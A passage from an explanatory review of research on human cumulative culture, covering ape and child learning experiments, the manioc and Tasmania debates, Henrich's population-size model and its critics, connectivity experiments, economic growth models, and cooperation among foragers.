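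These are correlations, and a lively child might both attract more help and be better at puzzles. Dean and colleagues think this unlikely, because teaching and gifts come from someone else. A more serious problem is that they never gave the box to children on their own. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, a later study co-written by Dean, did so and found that children could reach the last stage without any social support. The box experiments therefore show that groups of children build on earlier solutions much faster than groups of chimpanzees do, but not that groups of children can reach solutions that a single child could not.

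Chimpanzees may also stick too closely to methods that already work. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a food token out of a box and then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those who had watched her switched too. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave 167 children aged three to five a similar choice in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, and most adopted the better method. But 85% of those who switched later went back to an inefficient one, so young children don't reliably keep improvements.

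The primatologist Victoria Horner objects to the idea that chimpanzees lack cumulative culture altogether. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, she says they can imitate and help each other, and that there is some evidence of teaching when they crack nuts. But she thinks that if other species have cumulative culture at all, it is extremely rare.

### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

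Some researchers argue that apes never copy techniques from each other. On their view, a chimpanzee that sees others gathered around a termite mound becomes interested and works out for itself how to get the termites out. Every technique an ape uses would then lie within its "zone of latent solutions", the set of techniques an individual could invent alone. Two experiments published in March 2024 challenge this view.

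van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop the ball into a hole in the drawer and push the drawer back in. There were about 75 balls lying nearby, but in three months none of the 66 chimpanzees managed it. The team then trained one female in each group. Over the next 39 two-hour sessions, 14 others learned the trick, and all of them had watched a successful chimpanzee at least nine times first. Watching wasn't enough for everyone, since one chimpanzee saw the solution 406 times and never got it.

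*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for between 36 and 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. Even the bees trained as demonstrators needed about two days of training and a temporary reward under the blue tab. Fifteen untrained bees then spent up to 13 hours each paired with demonstrators. Five learned to open the box, though only two became proficient.

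Both results are evidence against the claim that only humans can learn what they couldn't have invented themselves. The baselines are weak because three months or 72 hours gives an animal far fewer chances to invent something than a lifetime does, and thieves took most of the chimpanzee team's video from the first stage. More importantly, the animals copied a trick that a human had designed and taught, and none of them added a third step.

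Wild chimpanzees may have added their own steps to existing techniques. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that some of their methods for digging out honey and termites look like local additions to a more widely shared repertoire. But Boesch infers this from differences between groups, because nobody saw the chimpanzees make these additions.

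### Improving things without understanding them

Cumulative culture would depend much less on individual intelligence if people could improve a tool without knowing how it works. Maxime Derex and three co-authors tested this in 2019. They asked people to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two setups and their speeds.

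Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, describes two physical effects that affect how fast a wheel goes. A wheel is easier to speed up when its weight is close to the axle, and an uneven arrangement of weights can give it a stronger initial push. The wheels got faster along the chains, but people at the end were no better than people at the start at predicting which of two wheels would win. In other chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Most theories covered only one of the two effects and discouraged the next person from exploring the other.

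The experiment shows that full understanding isn't necessary, but the participants had normal human brains, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the results don't rule out a role for causal reasoning. The task also made it easy to improve by copying, because every setup came with its exact speed. A hunter who tries a new glue may not find out for months whether it was better, and will have changed other things by then.

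#### Manioc

Henrich's main real-world example is manioc, also called cassava, a starchy root whose bitter varieties contain enough cyanide to poison people. The Tukanoan people of the Amazon scrape, wash and boil it, then leave it to rest for a few days. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. *Cassavas* (2022), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes a long passage in which Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the processing only removes the bitter taste. She finds a quicker way to do that and saves hours. Years later, her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning, and nobody can connect it with the change. Henrich concludes that people evolved to trust inherited practices over their own judgement.

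In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Olivier Morin criticised this example in detail. They note that the hard work comes in the steps up to and including boiling, which remove most of the poison. The benefits of these steps are obvious, because the food becomes less bitter and doesn't make people violently ill. Only the resting step protects against slow poisoning, and it takes time but hardly any effort. They asked Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich had relied on, whether resting changes the taste. Dufour replied that it gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, which Tukanoans strongly prefer.

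So a cook has a reason to wait that doesn't depend on faith in tradition. Mercier and Morin accept that Tukanoans might like the taste only because they grew up with it, and suggest a blind tasting with people from other cultures. Richerson and Boyd, longtime collaborators of Henrich, still used the manioc example in 2020, and they stress that harmful amounts of cyanide can be too small to taste. Dufour's answer is compatible with this point, because people could be choosing the flavour of fermentation and removing the cyanide by accident.

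People sometimes know more than Henrich's account suggests. A reader of Mercier and Morin's post pointed to the doctor Hans Rosling, who traced an outbreak of paralysis in 1981 to unprocessed manioc. The local people had always known that manioc needed three days of preparation, but they were hungry after selling their processed stock. Mercier answered that these symptoms seemed to be acute, whereas Henrich was writing about slow poisoning. The manioc case is good evidence that a practice can protect people who don't know why it works, but not that they copy it blindly.

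#### Other disputed examples

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) brought Henrich's examples to many readers outside anthropology, and some of them checked the details. One disputed example is the Naskapi of Labrador, who heated a caribou's shoulder blade and read the cracks to decide where to hunt. According to a theory from the 1950s, this made their choices random, so the caribou couldn't learn to avoid the hunters. The anthropologists Lothar Vollweiler and Alison Sanchez rejected the theory in 1983. They argued that the hunters didn't behave randomly and could steer the ritual towards the answer they wanted.

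Readers also objected to a passage about seal hunting that says the seal has to be cooked, because Inuit often ate the meat raw. Others replied that Inuit ate fresh kills raw but cooked some of the meat at camp over oil lamps, so the claim is exaggerated but not made up.

The general case for cumulative culture also rests on experiments and archaeology that don't depend on Henrich, so the few readers who concluded that they couldn't trust his book at all went too far. But the book's errors all make traditions look wiser or harder to work out than they were, which weakens the claim that individual reasoning had little to do with those traditions.

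### Refining a technique and finding a new one

Animal cultures can also improve over time. In one experiment, pairs of homing pigeons flew the same route repeatedly, and researchers regularly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. The routes got shorter with each generation of birds. This meets a loose definition of cumulative culture, so cumulative culture in that sense is not enough to make a species ecologically dominant.

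Derex argues that the pigeons could only refine a solution. The best possible route is a straight line, and a bird that flies it can't improve. Human technology keeps improving because people also use new natural effects. Chimpanzees, for example, sometimes bite branches into crude spears. If they got better at biting, they would soon reach a limit, since chewing makes the wood damp and crushes its fibres. A sharp stone removes that limit by cutting the fibres cleanly. After more refinement, the tip is so thin that it breaks, and the next advance is to harden it in a fire.

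The bicycle developed in the same way. Riders of the earliest models pushed themselves along with their feet. Makers then added pedals to the front wheel, which used leverage, and built the wheel larger and larger to cover more ground with each turn, until the machines were dangerously unstable. The chain drive solved this problem because a bicycle no longer needed a large wheel to go fast.

Discovering one effect can also lead people to others. People who kept fires going were more likely to notice that heat hardens wood, makes some foods safe to eat and makes some stones easier to flake. Some effects aren't useful until long after people discover them. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, but could do almost nothing with static electricity.

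This distinction is a problem for much of the laboratory evidence. The wheel experiment had a best possible setup, as do most tasks researchers use, such as folding a paper plane from a single sheet. These experiments mainly study refinement, which pigeons can also do. Using a new effect is harder because an inventor may have to do a lot of work, and accept worse results for a while, before the parts fit together. That probably takes more planning and causal reasoning than copying the faster of two wheels.

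Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing human culture with animal cultures and with other ways of passing on traits, including chemical marks that affect how genes work. They found that accumulation and accurate transmission both occur elsewhere, so neither can explain why human culture is special. According to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), humpback whale songs become more complex as they spread between groups, and chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years or longer. But these systems eventually reach a limit, while human culture has kept developing. Human culture also covers far more of life, from clothing to storytelling, whereas animal cultures affect only a few behaviours, such as courtship and feeding (The Conversation, *How are Humans Different From Other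 Animals?*).

"Open-ended" is a better description of human culture than "cumulative", but it is harder to test, because we can only observe that a process hasn't stopped yet, not that it never will. Calling culture open-ended also does little to explain why it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that open-endedness may depend on setting new goals, building complex ideas out of simpler ones and reasoning by analogy. If that is right, individual intelligence matters more to cumulative culture than the wheel experiment suggests.

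### When accumulation began

Stone tools are the best evidence for when cumulative culture began, because stone survives and shows how people worked it. The usual date is 2.0 to 2.5 million years ago, when human ancestors were making simple flakes and butchering large animals. *The transition from animal to human culture* (Andersson and Czárán, 2023) questions this date, because brains were still not much larger than an ape's and an individual might have been able to reinvent the flakes. It argues that the evidence for faithful copying is clear only from about half a million years ago.

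In 2024 the anthropologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault tried to date the start of cumulative culture by counting the steps in making stone tools. They estimated that up to about six steps were possible without any accumulated tradition. Toolmakers used two to four steps until about 1.8 million years ago. By 600,000 years ago some sequences had as many as 18, so Paige and Perreault concluded that accumulation had started by then.

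Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, reach a similar date by judging how people would have had to teach 103 skills and practices from the past 3.3 million years. They find that some form of open explanation, perhaps with gestures and speech, existed at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. These judgements are partly subjective, since modern archaeologists never learned the skills as children. All of these dates could also be too late, because earlier objects made of wood, hide or plant fibre may have rotted away.

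Andersson and Czárán also ask how faithful copying could have started. A poor copier does better by working things out alone, so natural selection does little to favour the first small improvements in copying. Similarly, messages in Prystawski and colleagues' game don't help until they carry enough bits. Andersson and Czárán propose that selection first acted on whole groups. In their account, when a group split in two, each half kept roughly the same mix of habits, and groups with a good mix grew and split more often. Useful combinations could then spread before anyone was good at copying. Their simulation shows only that this could work.

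A date of 600,000 years ago would make cumulative culture twice as old as *Homo sapiens* and place its start more than half a million years before the large animals began to disappear, so the ability to accumulate culture can't explain the timing of human dominance any better than brain size can. But unlike a brain, a stock of techniques can keep growing, and recombination makes it grow faster as it gets larger. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Most pairs are useless, but this would still produce a very long period of slow growth followed by rapid growth, which is roughly what the population figures show. Recombination doesn't explain why growth took off when it did. Climate and the number of people in contact with each other may have mattered.

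More inventions also do not necessarily mean more complexity. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that two studies often cited as evidence of rising complexity do not measure it. One counted important contributions to academic fields, and the other showed that new machines developed from older ones.

### The rising cost of learning

A larger stock of knowledge takes longer to learn. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, argues that this could eventually stop accumulation, because people would spend so long learning what is already known that they would have no time left to add to it.

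Mesoudi starts from a model by Henrich in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck. If the lucky gains outweigh the usual losses, average skill rises for ever. Mesoudi changed one assumption, making the losses grow with the amount there is to learn:

change in average skill per generation = β(0.577 + ln *N*) − α*z*

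Here *z* is the average skill in the previous generation, α is the share of it that learners typically lose, β is how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of people. Losses rise with skill, so skill stops growing when the two terms are equal, at *z* = β(0.577 + ln *N*)/α. Halving α doubles this ceiling. Doubling it through population growth alone would require a population of 1,000 to grow to nearly two million.

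Mathematics is Mesoudi's clearest example, because students learn it in roughly the order in which people discovered it. British children learn arithmetic, which is about 4,000 years old, at five to seven. They learn algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus, from the 1680s, at 16 to 18. Students learn measure theory, from around 1900, at 22 at the earliest, and master's students learn almost nothing more recent. Mesoudi also cites Benjamin Jones's analysis of 294 Nobel laureates and inventors. The age at which they were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000, mostly because they started later. The average age at which Nobel laureates finished their doctorates rose by four years over the same century.

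The evidence for longer training is good, but a hard limit is much less certain. Mesoudi's models allow for inventions that make learning easier, and there have been many, from decimal notation to textbooks. Students also don't have to repeat every historical mistake, such as the Babylonian system of counting in sixties. Any limit would also apply only to what one person can learn. A physicist doesn't need to know how to make glass, as long as someone else can make it and is willing to supply it.

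## Numbers: how population size and contact affect invention

A population can know more than any of its members. The BaYaka, who forage in the Congo Basin, use 32 medicinal plants, but *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that no individual knew all of them. Some researchers call such a population a collective brain, meaning that it invents as a single system. In their view, its output depends on its size, how connected its members are and how accurately they learn from one another.

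*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* gives two reasons why larger groups should have more tools. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger group will invent more. It will also lose fewer techniques, because more people know each one. Few people dispute this logic, but anthropologists have argued for twenty years about how much it explains.

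### Henrich's model

Much of the argument concerns a short formula that Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, derived from a few assumptions about learning. Mesoudi later adapted this model. In the original, the copying loss for a given skill is fixed.

Suppose *N* people make fishing nets, and every learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Henrich assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The most common result falls short of the best net-maker's skill by an amount α, the copying loss, and β measures how widely the results spread. The change in average skill from one generation to the next follows in three steps:

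1. In the older generation, the best of *N* people is ahead of the average by β ln *N*, on average. Larger groups have better best members, but each doubling of the group adds only about 0.69β.
2. The learners' average falls short of the best person's skill by α − εβ, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The εβ is there because the few very good results pull the average up.
3. Subtracting the loss from the lead gives:

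change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

The change in skill is zero at a critical number of learners, *N*\* = exp(α/β − ε). Skill improves above that number and decays below it. If α/β is 7, a group needs about 616 learners to keep the skill. If α/β is 8, it needs about 1,674.

| α/β (how hard the skill is to copy) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
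|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

So if a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the easiest of these skills keeps improving, but more slowly, while the middle one stops improving and starts to decay. People could reinvent the harder skill many times and still lose it, because too few learners would match the inventor.

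A wider spread of results helps a skill survive, because more varied errors include more lucky ones. *N*\* therefore depends on both the size of the usual error and how much errors vary, so transmission fidelity alone doesn't determine whether a skill survives.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, according to Henrich. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none after that.

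To estimate *N*, Henrich started with 4,000 Tasmanians, left out children and assumed that men and women learned different skills. This gives about 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people, who rarely take up new practices. In the model, a population that size could keep a skill with an α/β of 7 but not one with an α/β of 8. Simple skills can also improve while difficult ones decay, and Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer as bone tools declined. But nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian skill, so the model could fit almost any mixture of gains and losses.

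Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up these tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich answers by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. The Ona and Yahgan made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

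*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects this account of Tasmania. It argues that bone points are the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making things that were harder to produce, such as woven baskets, waterproof shelters and necklaces of pierced shells. Henrich's longer list of losses includes tools Tasmanians may never have had. Even the apparent loss of fishing is disputed, since the early fish bones might have come from the stomachs of seals.

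The two sides also describe the same boats differently. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming. Henrich's best reply about the bone points is that people probably used some bone tools to make warm clothing, so an easily made tool could have been part of a more difficult craft. That is plausible, but it's an inference from wear marks and from how other peoples used similar tools. Tasmania illustrates the model well, but it is weak evidence that the model is correct.

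### Whether people copy the best

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Many studies of small-scale societies find that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copy only their parents, or only the most common behaviour, larger populations don't become more skilled.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied later that year that the original paper had already covered a mixture. If learners copy the best person a share *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by *p*:

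change in average skill = *p*[−α + β(ε + ln *N*)]

Change is slower when *p* is small, but the critical number of learners stays the same. The equation optimistically assumes that nothing is lost when people copy a parent. Still, it shows that learning mostly from parents doesn't rule out an effect of population size.

In most of the societies that Henrich and colleagues review, people learn the basics at home and later improve by copying someone better. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learn from great elephant hunters. Khanty men in Siberia inherit their father's ski design and then adjust it, sometimes by copying others. Henrich and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because the model requires only some copying of skilled people, which seems to be common. We don't know how common it was 50,000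 years ago.

### Comparing toolkits

Islands are a good place to test the model because their populations are easier to separate. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing equipment in ten Pacific island groups at about the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and each tool's working parts. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16.

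In a sample of ten cases from Oceania, islands with more people had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tools. The effect is real in this sample but modest, and the sample is very small. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that the Oceanian data don't support Henrich's model at all.

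Studies with larger samples reach different results for farmers and foragers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 groups that grew crops or kept animals. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools they used to get food and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools, and the risk of running out of food didn't explain the result. But *Tool use as adaptation* reports that the evidence from North American hunter-gatherers favoured environmental risk as the explanation. People at greater risk of starving had more specialised tools, perhaps because a failed hunt was more dangerous for them. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) goes further and argues that all the hunter-gatherer data support the risk explanation and contradict Henrich's.

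Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two found an effect of population, and neither controlled for specialisation, which could be the real cause. A society large enough to support a full-time blacksmith can have complicated ironwork without everyone learning it.

Henrich and colleagues reply that several of the six negative studies use the same or very similar data, and that one contains no empirical test. They also say the studies used the wrong population figure, counting members of a tribe or language group when *N* is the number of people who learn from each other. Foragers such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ache of Paraguay learn from people well outside their own bands, so a small band could belong to a large pool of learners.

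Both complaints are fair, but the second makes the theory harder to disprove. If a small group has many tools, a defender of the theory can say it must have had a lot of contact with other groups. Researchers can avoid this problem only by measuring contact separately, as Kline and Boyd tried to do. So far, the evidence that population size affects invention is better for farmers than for foragers. That matters because the people who lived alongside the last mammoths were foragers, and there were at most a few million of them.

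Population size also doesn't clearly explain the bursts of new tools and ornaments that archaeologists call the Upper Palaeolithic transition. In 2009 Adam Powell and two co-authors argued that the transition happened in each region once its population became dense enough. Vaesen and colleagues reply that newer genetic estimates place the African transition when populations were shrinking and the European one when the population was at its lowest. Both sets of estimates are too rough to settle the question.

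### Experiments with larger groups

In a 2013 laboratory experiment, Derex and co-workers assigned 366 male students to groups of two to sixteen, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students drew virtual arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer. The net earned more but was harder to make. According to Henrich and colleagues, small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and make the arrowhead instead, as the model predicts. But Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups did worse.

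Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, also found no benefit from larger groups. They asked 543 students to make paper planes. Some students worked alone and made eight planes each. The others worked in chains of eight generations. Each of them saw one, two or four planes from the previous generation, then made one. The students had the same average time to look at each plane, however many they saw.

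When students saw one earlier plane, the distance flown increased by 1.21 metres between the first generation and the eighth. It increased by only 0.22 metres when they saw two, and fell by 0.23 metres when they saw four. Yet from the start, the larger groups had better planes to copy. Students who saw more planes copied them less accurately, possibly because they couldn't keep so many designs in mind.

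These results conflict less than they seem to. In the experiments where large groups did better, students could pick out the most successful examples and ignore the rest, which is close to what Henrich's model assumes. Fay and colleagues made students look at every plane. A larger group therefore helps only if learners can find the good ideas without studying all the bad ones. This was probably easier for hunters, who could see who brought home the most meat, than for people choosing medicines.

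A natural experiment in Tonga partly addresses the worry that laboratory tasks are artificial. Adrian Bell studied women learning a difficult weaving technique, estimated α and β from their results, and concluded that the women could plausibly lose skill if their teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had in fact lost the technique after European contact and had begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

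### Too much contact

In Henrich's model, more contact always helps because it increases *N*. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found an exception. They gave students six virtual ingredients and asked them to stop a virus by combining three at a time. Discoveries followed two separate lines, A and B. A good mixture on either line unlocked a new ingredient, which made better mixtures possible, and so on. The best remedies needed the third new ingredient from each line.

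Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that the experiment involved 144 students in groups of six, with 72 attempts per student. In half the groups, everyone saw what the other five had made after every attempt. Derex and Boyd split each of the other groups into three pairs. Members of a pair saw only each other's remedies until the second half, when there were a few exchange visits.

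Fully connected groups did better at first, but on average they stopped improving after about 35 attempts. Once someone had made progress on one line, the others copied it, and nobody wanted to go back to the weak early remedies on the other line. None of the 12 fully connected groups completed both lines, while seven of the 12 partly connected groups completed both and then combined them. Three of the other five failed because all their pairs had happened to follow the same line.

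Derex and Boyd designed the puzzle to reward combining separate lines of discovery. Copying was also easy, so isolated pairs, unlike a small band, ran no risk of forgetting what they knew. They cite another experiment in which well-connected groups did better because people could reach any solution without making earlier discoveries first. Their own task is probably closer to the history of technology, where inventors often combine things that developed separately, such as the lever and the wheel in a wheelbarrow.

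If isolation causes forgetting and constant contact causes everyone to think alike, an intermediate amount of contact should work best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, found such a middle point in a simulation. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* did too, but only for the group's average payoff. As people gained more contacts, the most advanced technique kept improving while the number of different techniques fell. The best amount of contact therefore depends on whether a society needs depth in one skill or a wide range of skills.

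Contact may also explain some changes that population size can't. During the Upper Palaeolithic, tools and raw materials began to travel long distances, and people wore more beads and other ornaments that may have marked which group they belonged to. Derex and Boyd suggest that groups with different traditions were meeting more often and combining what they knew. Such contact would allow technology to advance quickly even if the population didn't grow, though better technology could also have made long journeys easier.

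Models differ greatly in how much a larger connected population should gain. In Henrich's, the benefit grows with the logarithm of *N*. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, the number of tools grows with *N*² for some kinds of invention and *N*⁴ for inventions that combine existing tools. Merging two equal populations would then give four or sixteen times as many tools as one of them had alone. The Oceanian figures are far from fitting either rule, since even under *N*² Hawaii would have needed tens of thousands of times as many tools as Malekula.

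### More people, more ideas

Economists have applied the same reasoning to the whole of human history. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. If each person has a fixed chance of a useful idea, technology improves faster when there are more people. Kremer added an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. Together these give a simple rule:

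population growth rate = *k* × population

Here *k* is a constant. Growth under this rule accelerates much more than compound interest does, because the growth rate itself rises with the population.

The population figures from the timeline fit this rule surprisingly well. From the foraging period to the farming period, the typical population rose about 22-fold and the growth rate about 42-fold. From the farming period to the industrial one, they rose about 43-fold and 17-fold, respectively. But the earliest figures are close to guesses, and the rule stopped working in the 1960s, when the growth rate began to fall although the population was larger than ever. Kremer attributes this to people having fewer children once they become rich enough.

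Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most people, had the densest population and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and Tasmania. The population of Flinders Island, a much smaller island between Australia and Tasmania, had died out. Kremer's theory predicts this order, but these places also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

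Some newer evidence suggests that population growth was self-reinforcing long before industrialisation. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) roughly estimated population in eight parts of the world from the number of radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites. During major expansions, growth rates tended to rise with population, as they did in Western countries during industrialisation. Australia was one of the eight, so the pattern doesn't seem to require farming. However, the method depends on where archaeologists have dug, and it can't separate the effect of new ideas from other benefits of a larger population, such as cooperation.

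Kremer's simplest version assumes that research gets no harder as knowledge grows. Charles Jones dropped this assumption in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

new ideas per year = δ*L*^λ*A*^φ

In this formula *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of ideas and δ is a constant. If λ is less than 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The value of φ determines whether old ideas help or hinder new ones. When φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth in ideas. Steady growth then requires the number of researchers to keep growing, and in the long run ideas grow at the rate λ*n*/(1 − φ), where *n* is the growth rate of *L*.

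The evidence favours Jones. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors, estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This means that progress slows once the number of researchers stops growing. Kremer's account of the past could still be right, because growth can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as each improvement adds enough people.

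### Where numbers do not help

Large numbers alone do not make a species dominant. Antarctic krill and ants both far outnumber people. Tens of millions of bison lived in North America before European settlement, many times the number of people alive when the mammoths began to disappear. Hunters with rifles nearly wiped out the bison within a century.

Henrich's formula suggests why. When *p* is zero, so that nobody copies the most skilled, average skill doesn't change, whatever the size of *N*. Animals can still make complicated things without social learning. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich give the example of African weaverbirds, which knot and weave grass into hanging nests as intricate as some human houses. But the nest's design comes from natural selection, so a bird that stumbled on a better knot couldn't pass it on to its neighbours.

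Boyd and colleagues cite work by Charles Perreault, who compared changes in pots, stone points and houses with changes in fossil teeth and bones. The artifacts changed about 50 times as fast per generation. Bacteria can adapt quickly without culture because their generations last minutes, but large animals can't.

Population size also can't explain why the population grew. For most of the last 10,000 years, it grew because people could produce more food, so a large population was partly a result of earlier inventions. Farm animals multiplied for the same reason. There are about three chickens for every person, and next year's number depends on what people want to eat.

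## Social coordination: cooperation, division of labour and conquest

Large numbers help only if people can gather without fighting. Chimpanzees often can't, because neighbouring communities may kill outsiders. People work with relatives, friends and strangers they will never meet again, and some researchers think this cooperation matters more to human success than cleverness does.

### Shared goals

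The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who co-wrote the ratchet comparison, traces human cooperation to shared intentionality, the ability to form a joint goal in which each partner has a part to play and both know that they are committed. Two people carrying a table have a joint goal, unlike two people walking side by side to the same bus stop.

Chimpanzees in the Ivory Coast hunt monkeys in groups, with some chasing while others block the escape routes. Christophe Boesch, who watched these hunts for years, describes real roles that take a long time to learn. Tomasello thinks each chimpanzee is just taking the best remaining position from which to catch the monkey itself. It is hard to tell who is right by watching hunts, because the chimpanzees would move in much the same way in either case.

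In 2006 Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello had an adult play games and solve simple problems with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months, and with three young chimpanzees raised by people. Partway through, the adult stopped taking part. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to start again, but no chimpanzee did. This is thin evidence, though, because there were only three chimpanzees and their partner was human. When Raphaela Heesen and colleagues interrupted bonobos that were grooming each other, the bonobos tended to go back to the same partner, which suggests that apes have at least some sense of a joint activity.

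Dividing the reward may be harder than working together, and a custom of group hunting won't last long if the strongest hunter keeps all the meat. In a 2011 study by Katharina Hamann and colleagues, three-year-olds shared a reward more equally when they had worked together to pull it in than when they had received it without effort. Chimpanzees' sharing did not depend on whether they had worked together.

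### Norms and punishment

Goodwill isn't enough to sustain cooperation when people can profit from others' work without contributing. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied this in 2002 with a four-player game. Each player started with 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pot. For every token in the pot, each of the four received 0.4 tokens. If everyone gave everything, each player ended up with 32. But a player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything ended up with 44.

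Contributions fell over repeated rounds, as the incentive to free-ride would suggest. When players could pay one token to make another player lose three, contributions rose and stayed high. The groups changed every round, so punishers couldn't expect to benefit if the players they punished contributed more later.

Punishment discourages whatever behaviour people choose to punish, which isn't always selfishness. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities, players in some cities also punished those who gave the most. Anthropologists seldom see people in small societies take on a personal loss to punish someone single-handedly. People there are more likely to gossip, mock the offender or move away.

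Group punishment can work on a large scale without a state. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied the Turkana, herders in Kenya who raid their neighbours for cattle in parties of several hundred men. Many of the raiders are neither relatives nor close neighbours, and no officer can order them to fight. If a man deserts or hangs back, the community discusses it, and men of his age group may beat or fine him.

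### Camps of non-relatives

Foragers live in camps that include people from outside their extended families. Kim Hill and colleagues compared 32 present-day foraging societies in 2011 and found that parents, children and siblings generally made up less than a tenth of a camp. Sons and daughters might both stay or both leave, whereas male chimpanzees stay in the group where they were born.

Camps also belong to larger networks. Andrea Migliano and Lucio Vinicius report in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that forager families move every 16 days on average, ranging from 6 days among the Ache of Paraguay to 63 in one Kalahari group. Families keep meeting friends, in-laws and relatives from other camps. A forager may see more than 300 men use tools over a lifetime, while a male chimpanzee sees about 20.

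That difference is large enough to matter in Henrich's model of skill. If these figures stand for *N*, the number of people a learner can copy from, then 20 people could sustain a skill with an α/β of up to about 3.6, and 300 people could sustain a skill with an α/β of up to about 6.3. The calculation is rough, because watching someone once isn't the same as learning from them.

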